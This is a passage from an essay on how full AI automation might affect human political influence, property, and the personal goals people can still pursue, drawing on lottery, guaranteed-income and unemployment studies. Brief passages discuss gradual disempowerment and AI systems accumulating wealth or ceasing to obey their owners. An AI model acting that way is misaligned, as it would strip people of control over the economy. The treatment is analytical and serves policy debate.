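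These rulers may be generous partly because they fear unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on its people, and Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,600. Rulers who could rely on autonomous police would have less to fear from a crowd. Doing useful work has not secured the same benefits for foreign workers. They live under the same governments and do much more of the work than citizens, but receive few of the benefits because they have no political claim to them.

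### Losing influence without a takeover

The intelligence curse occurs only if rulers follow their incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no ruler or machine tried to take it from them.

One argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Companies need customers and staff, governments need taxpayers and officials, and cultures need people to write songs and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, each institution can drift away from what people want without breaking down. Drift in one then makes the others harder to correct.

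In one scenario, a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and, to avoid driving them away, uses their systems to help draft the rules. Officials approve the drafts because they are better than anything the officials could write. Voters ask their own AI agents whether the rules are fair, and much of those agents' training came from other AI systems. Elections continue, and each step looks like an improvement. After 20 years, though, a majority that wanted a different policy might not know how to write it or be able to find officials who could carry it out.

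This mechanism is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues have not shown how fast it would work or that it would leave people with no influence. People could also use AI to counteract it. An agent that can read a 900-page bill in seconds and explain who benefits would help an ordinary voter understand legislation better than she does now. How much this helps depends on whether the agents serve their users faithfully, which the companies that supply them partly control.

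### Whether votes and property would hold

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objected in 2026 that the owners of capital do not simply control law, votes and institutions. Rich people already own most of the shares in every democracy, yet governments tax them to support people who own nothing. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that welfare states long ago solved the problem of supporting people without jobs, such as children, pensioners and carers, and that more productive technology only makes this easier. He thinks governments need only use the tools they already have.

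Both are right that people today keep their rights even if they are economically useless. A severely disabled person who will never work has the same vote as a banker. But these rights, like pensions, exist in states that still need workers, so we can infer little from them about a state that doesn't.

History offers some evidence for each side. British landowners controlled Parliament in 1832 and gave up that control over the following century, which they would not have done if wealth alone determined who made the law. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) explain such reforms as a concession to the threat of revolution. If they are right, the law still depended on who had power, and poor people had some because they were numerous and dangerous to ignore.

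However, institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander accepts that cheap AI labour removes a major pressure on states to serve their citizens, but he expects established democracies to last at least a while. Like Mowshowitz, he thinks that very little redistribution might be enough. Staging a coup to avoid such a small tax would hardly be worthwhile. The low cost of redistribution is probably the strongest reason for optimism about payments, although it gives people no say over anything else.

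The owners might not be safe either. The writer Fernando Borretti argued in 2026 that even they would lose control. Europe's landed aristocracy went into the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and over the next 200 years lost most of its relative position to people who built new kinds of business. AI systems that could own property would only have to keep a small part of the wealth they created:

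| Share of the economy that passes to AI each year | Human share after 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of what people own | 74% | 37% |
| 5% of what people own | 21% | 0.6% |

In the lower row, people's total wealth would still grow by 14% a year if the economy grew by 20%. They could be far richer than now and have almost no influence over the economy's direction. Many aristocrats also stayed rich, and most of their houses were never confiscated.

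Legal ownership gives even less control when the owner cannot follow what the managers are doing. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and does not try to run the companies. Shareholders in a superintelligent firm would have to rely on its managers' reports. Mowshowitz argues that the idea of people living as owners has hidden assumptions, including that everyone will respect property claims indefinitely, at any scale. A public wealth fund depends on the same assumption. It would protect people against private owners who refused to share, but would do little against AI systems that no longer obeyed any owner.

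A more ordinary danger is that a government decides to pay less. People could reduce this risk by bargaining for shares and constitutional rights now, while companies need staff and states need taxpayers, because anyone trying to remove those rights later would face opposition. How well people are protected would depend on what exactly the rights cover. Alaska's constitution protects the capital in its oil fund but not the dividend, which lawmakers have cut.

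## Which personal goals survive the loss of market value

Suppose a constitution did protect the dividend, and the dividend paid every adult enough to live comfortably for life, without conditions. Nobody would then need to compete with superintelligent firms. Being unable to earn a living would matter only for goals that depend on earning one, and many don't. A person can learn Italian with time, a teacher and perhaps a trip to Rome, but to become the best-paid architect in Milan she would need clients who prefer her to every machine.

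### What a goal needs

| Goal | What it needs | What happens if nobody will pay for human work |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and learning | Time and money | Easier, because people have more time |
| Relationships | Other people | Mostly unchanged, except for friendships with colleagues |
| Achievement | A result that is one's own | Survives if the person sets the standard, but not if it means beating everyone |
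| Recognition | An audience | Harder, because more people compete for the same attention |
| Influence | Resources that others lack | Passes to those who own capital or hold office |
| Contribution | Work that matters to somebody | Survives among people who know each other, and shrinks elsewhere |

An amateur pianist who wants to play a Schubert sonata well can still pursue that goal if her work loses its market value. She could hear better pianists on recordings before her first lesson, and she took up the piano anyway. With a secure income, she can practise during the hours she used to spend at the office, and an AI teacher could listen to her every day.

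Most of a parent's goals survive for a different reason, which is that they depend on his relationship with his child. A four-year-old who shouts for her father to watch her jump into the pool wants him in particular to watch. Machines might be better at teaching her and diagnosing her illnesses, but he would still decide to call the doctor and sit with her afterwards. He might lose the hope of giving her a better start than other children, since a good school would no longer lead to a good job.

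A novelist's goal of being read is harder to achieve. Suppose the 10,000 adults in a town each read six novels a year, and 20 of them write one. If they read only one another's books, each novel gets 3,000 readers on average. If 2,000 people use their new free time to write a novel, the average falls to 30, and if nine tenths of the novels people read are written by AI, it falls to three. App developers already face a mild version of this, because the number of apps has grown but the number of downloads has not. A novelist who would be happy with a reading group of 30 can still have one, but a novelist who wants to be famous is much less likely to succeed than today.

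A cheese shop owner who likes choosing the cheese and talking to customers could keep doing both if her income covered the shop's losses. But she may also want the shop to make a profit, because that shows customers value it enough to cover its costs. She can't achieve that goal without market success. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, separates the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued human roles. The distinction matters here because the owner may also keep her neighbours' spare keys and notice when an elderly customer hasn't come in for a week, which nobody pays her to do and a cheaper rival would not necessarily take over.

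A secure income is little help to a scientist who wants to be the first to discover something. Mathematicians who had worked for years on the Navier–Stokes problem can study the proof that OpenAI's agents found, but they can no longer be the first to find one. A scientist could still work out an answer herself without looking it up, as people do with crosswords. She would get the pleasure of understanding it, but not of knowing something that nobody had known before.

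### Rising from the bottom

Someone born poor who wants to rise may have the most to lose. In the essay that preceded *The Intelligence Curse*, Rudolf Laine argued that talented people can rise today because talent is surprisingly hard to buy. It is scarce, rich investors struggle to recognise it, and the people who have it often care more about their own projects than about pay. Laine's example is Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history but fell far behind it.

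AI that can do all work would remove this obstacle for the rich. An owner who found one AI that was a brilliant researcher could run a thousand copies of it, and none of them would have plans of its own. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for a founder. Laine therefore expects people's positions to depend mostly on what their families owned when such AI arrived, even if everyone receives a generous income. The best case he imagines is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and much more static.

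He thinks politics may be the least affected route upwards, because voters will probably still want human politicians. But it has room for very few people, since the US Congress has only 535 seats, or about one for every 500,000 adults. Sport and entertainment could also make a few people in each field rich.

Laine's argument is about rank, but a poor child may also want a warm house, a good doctor and parents who are not worried about the rent. In today's economy she needs talent or luck to get all of these, while a secure income would provide them without either. Whether she would be better off depends on how much she wanted to escape poverty and how much she wanted to overtake other people.

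In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above others. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, enough to satisfy the absolute needs. He thought the relative needs might be insatiable, and the competition for positional goods suggests that they may be.

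Keynes expected people to share out the remaining work in a 15-hour week. Incomes have grown about as much as he predicted, but full-time employees still work more than twice those hours. Deloitte's *AI and the end of work* concludes from the history of technology that societies absorb new machines without abolishing work. But people who work long hours today earn extra money, which they can use to get ahead of their neighbours. If an hour of work earned only a cent, they would have to compete in some other way, such as with their gardens or their chess ratings.

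Keynes did not think the change would be easy. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, quotes his remark that people had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". Keynes pointed to the wives of rich men, who no longer had to cook, clean or mend and could not find anything as absorbing to do instead.

### When hobbies lose their purpose too

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for money, but people still have practical reasons to do other things, such as exercising to stay healthy or practising to get better at the piano. In deep redundancy, technology removes these reasons too. If a pill could keep people fit and a medical procedure could give them the skill to play the piano, they would not need to exercise or practise. They would not even need to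 shop if a machine could predict what they would like more accurately than they could.

Bostrom replies that people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as they do when they play a game, or find purposes in traditions and in what other people want from them. For example, a friend who asks a pianist to play at her wedding would not be satisfied with a recording, even if the playing on it were better.

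The pianist could also refuse the procedure, just as many hikers walk up mountains that have cable cars. Their choice is good evidence that people can enjoy effort they don't need to make. It is weaker evidence that a whole life of such effort would satisfy someone who wants to be useful, because hikers usually also have jobs.

### Whether anyone would miss you

Restrepo ends his paper on wages by discussing people's wish to be useful. He writes that work gave people "the sense that they would be missed". If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but an economy run on compute would hardly be affected.

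Most workers are already easy to replace one at a time. When a cashier in Ohio resigns, the supermarket hires another, with no noticeable effect on the economy. Still, she belongs to a group that nobody can do without, and she has colleagues who ask where she went. Superintelligence would end the group's importance, but her sister and her choir would still miss her if she were gone, because they want her in particular.

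People may stop feeling useful before they lose their jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a July working paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who calls this a "meaning externality". In his theoretical model, when a company publicly shows that a machine can do a task, the task seems less valuable even to people who still do it for the same pay. A translator might take less pride in translating a contract once she knows that her client's software could have done it in a second. Chess is a counterexample, since people still play it, but chess players were never useful in the way a translator is.

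Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, describes an emerging consensus that relationships will remain once machines can do everything else. She adds that before industrialisation there was very little sense that work in itself could be dignified or meaningful, and that people were defined by their place in a dense social world. She thinks the forecast is right and is afraid of it. Her fear is reasonable, because no government can guarantee that anyone will be popular. A shy man can now earn his neighbours' respect by being good at mending boilers, but he would have to be good company if only relationships counted.

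In Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen predicts the opposite problem, that people will have so much meaning in their lives that it exhausts them. He says that AI has made him busier and that the stakes for the world will be very high. For example, he expects that the lobbies, think tanks and charities around Washington will have to be rebuilt. His prediction is plausible for the years of transition and for people with his connections. It applies less to people whom nobody asks to help, or to anyone once machines can rebuild a charity better than people can.

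### Lottery winners and guaranteed incomes

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on several groups of people who have an income without having to work for it. In studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85 to 89% kept working. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. Winners spend about 11% of their prize on extra leisure over their lifetime.

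Not all of the Swedish winners could afford to stop working, however. Their average prize was just under $400,000 in today's money, which would pay less than $20,000 a year at a 5% return. In one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, so those winners could choose whether to work. The ones who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, which implies that the few who quit had won around $20 million. People seem to like having a job, but more of them quit when they win enough money.

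Money without work does not seem to make people miserable. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared big winners with similar players who had won less. The big winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference had not faded after a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

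In a survey, people sound much keener to leave. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, questioned 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share was similar among people with low incomes (21%), middle incomes (18%) and high incomes (22%). Jacobs also sorted workers by what they mainly value in their job:

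| Main reason for valuing the job | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Belonging and company | 23% |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% |

The survey and the lottery studies do not necessarily conflict. Jacobs offered people hypothetical money in exchange for leaving their jobs, while lottery winners can keep both the prize and the salary. It is also easier to say that you would resign than to do it. Workers who valued purpose asked for a median of 80% of their salary, only a little more than the 70% asked for by those who valued pay. So for many people, the benefits of a job other than pay are real but not worth much money.

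OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund, ran the largest American test of a guaranteed income. From late 2020, it randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the $1,000 group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. Leisure increased more than any other use of their time. They did not find better jobs, and their education did not clearly increase, except perhaps among the youngest. Their stress and mental health improved, but only in the first year.

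These results give little support to the idea that money will lead many people to start new projects. But $1,000 a month is not enough to live on, and the recipients knew the payments would stop after three years, so it would have been unwise to give up a career for the piano. The trial and the lotteries also took place in societies where most people work. Winners who kept their jobs had colleagues to return to and customers who needed them, while a superintelligent economy might not offer them such a job at any salary.

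### What people lose when they lose a job

Unemployed people have more free time, but they usually didn't choose it. According to Chan and colleagues, they are much less satisfied with their lives than people in work, and lost income explains only part of the gap. Yet some research finds that their average mood during the day is about the same, because they spend more time on leisure and less on work they don't enjoy. In Denmark, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die in that year, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty alone is unlikely to be the cause.

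The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides pay, a job provides five unintended benefits: structure to the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in a purpose larger than one's own. Her account grew out of a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large factory closed in 1929, leaving about three quarters of families without work. People had far more time to read, and the library stopped charging, but the number of books they borrowed fell by about half in two years.

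Marienthal suggests that free time alone is not enough for enjoyment and learning, but the villagers were also very poor. The psychologist David Fryer objected to Jahoda's theory, arguing that unemployment does its harm mainly through money worries, which make it impossible to plan. A study of unemployed Australians supported both. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt, but status, a structured day and a shared purpose also mattered, while social contact and regular activity did not.

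Status may matter more than how people spend the day. In Germany, unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age, although their income and routine hardly changed. Across Europe, depression fell by 23% when people passed the age at which they could retire early. For many of them, the only change was that nobody expected them to have a job any more. In Britain, losing a job hurt less when a partner or many people in the region were also out of work. The shame might therefore fade if nearly everyone lost their market value together, though it would probably be worst when about half of people still had jobs.

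Marienthal is a reason to doubt that this would be enough, since apathy spread there even though most of the village was out of work. Poverty might explain the difference, because the villagers had lost their income as well as their jobs.

Retired people show that life without a job can go well. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study found that about 70% felt much the same as they retired, 25% felt worse and then recovered, and 5% felt steadily better. It included only people who lived at least eight years into retirement, which may have left out some of the unhappiest. But stopping work speeds up the decline in memory and other abilities, and the 20 to 30% of retirees who felt forced to stop fare much worse than those who chose to. Similarly, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were doing worse than mothers who worked for the money and would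 rather have been at home.

Retirees are an imperfect model for a 22-year-old who will never have a job. A retired nurse can look back on 40 years of caring for patients, and her neighbours think she has earned her rest. The 22-year-old would have no career to look back on, and neighbours would not think a life without work was deserved unless people stopped judging one another by their work.

Other activities can replace some of what a job provided. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and the benefits appear from about an hour a week. But they may feel useful because a charity really needs them, which is harder to arrange when a robot could do the same task. Governments could also create jobs. Men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, an American work programme of the 1930s, lived about a year longer as a result and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes.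 But they were planting trees and building parks that the country wanted, and they could look for other jobs afterwards.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022) think governments should encourage work if its benefits reach people other than the worker, but suspect that other ways of providing those benefits would be better in the long run. That seems right, because paying someone to do a job that everyone knows is unnecessary would give her a routine and some company, but probably not the feeling that she would be missed.

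### When the payment is too small

So far the income has been comfortable, unconditional and permanent. Without that assumption, even goals that never needed a market can fail. Suppose the cheese shop loses $15,000 a year. In the example where land and energy stayed plentiful, a household that rents its home could live as it does now for $21,800:

| Yearly payment to the household | What it can afford |
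|---|---|
| $40,000 | Its present life, and the shop |
| $21,800 | Its present life, but not the shop |
| $13,800 | No status goods, and no services from people, such as piano lessons |
| $10,300 | Only half as much land as well, perhaps far from friends and family |

Projects that need a lot of space or other people's time fail first, along with attempts to gain influence by spending money. Recognition becomes harder for a novelist who can't travel to meet readers. Learning from an AI tutor costs almost nothing, so it would remain possible in all but the lowest rows of the table. Relationships suffer when people have to move apart, and a family could face this long before it went hungry.

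### When the payer sets conditions

Conditions on support can block even goals that cost nothing. If recipients had to do 30 hours a week of assigned community work, the pianist and the parent would lose the time that made them better off. If they had to stay in one region, a grandmother could not move closer to her grandchildren. A rule against criticising the government would not affect the pianist, but it would stop the campaigner and perhaps the novelist.

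Payments can come with such a condition even if nobody writes it down. Chan and colleagues report that when Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities after oil prices fell, and citizens protested, the authorities often responded by restricting public life and increasing repression. Citizens who depend on one payer for their living have to be careful about what they say. Influence and contribution to public life are therefore the first goals they lose, even if the payment is large enough to buy a boat.

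### When the payment could stop

A payment that might end does most harm to goals that take a long time. If there is a 5% chance each year that it stops for good, someone planning a concert next month can ignore the risk. But a couple who want a child need the money for 18 years, and the chance that it lasts that long is only about 40%. The same risk affects someone who plans to spend ten years on a novel or move to a town just for its choir. Fryer described this harm, which people could suffer even if every payment arrived on time.

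Financially dependent spouses give some idea of what it could be like to depend on a payment after full automation. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones, which suggests that the money makes it possible for them to leave. After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because many of the women had given up years of paid work to raise children. These women could at least look for a job, while someone whose payment stopped after full automation would have no job to go back to.
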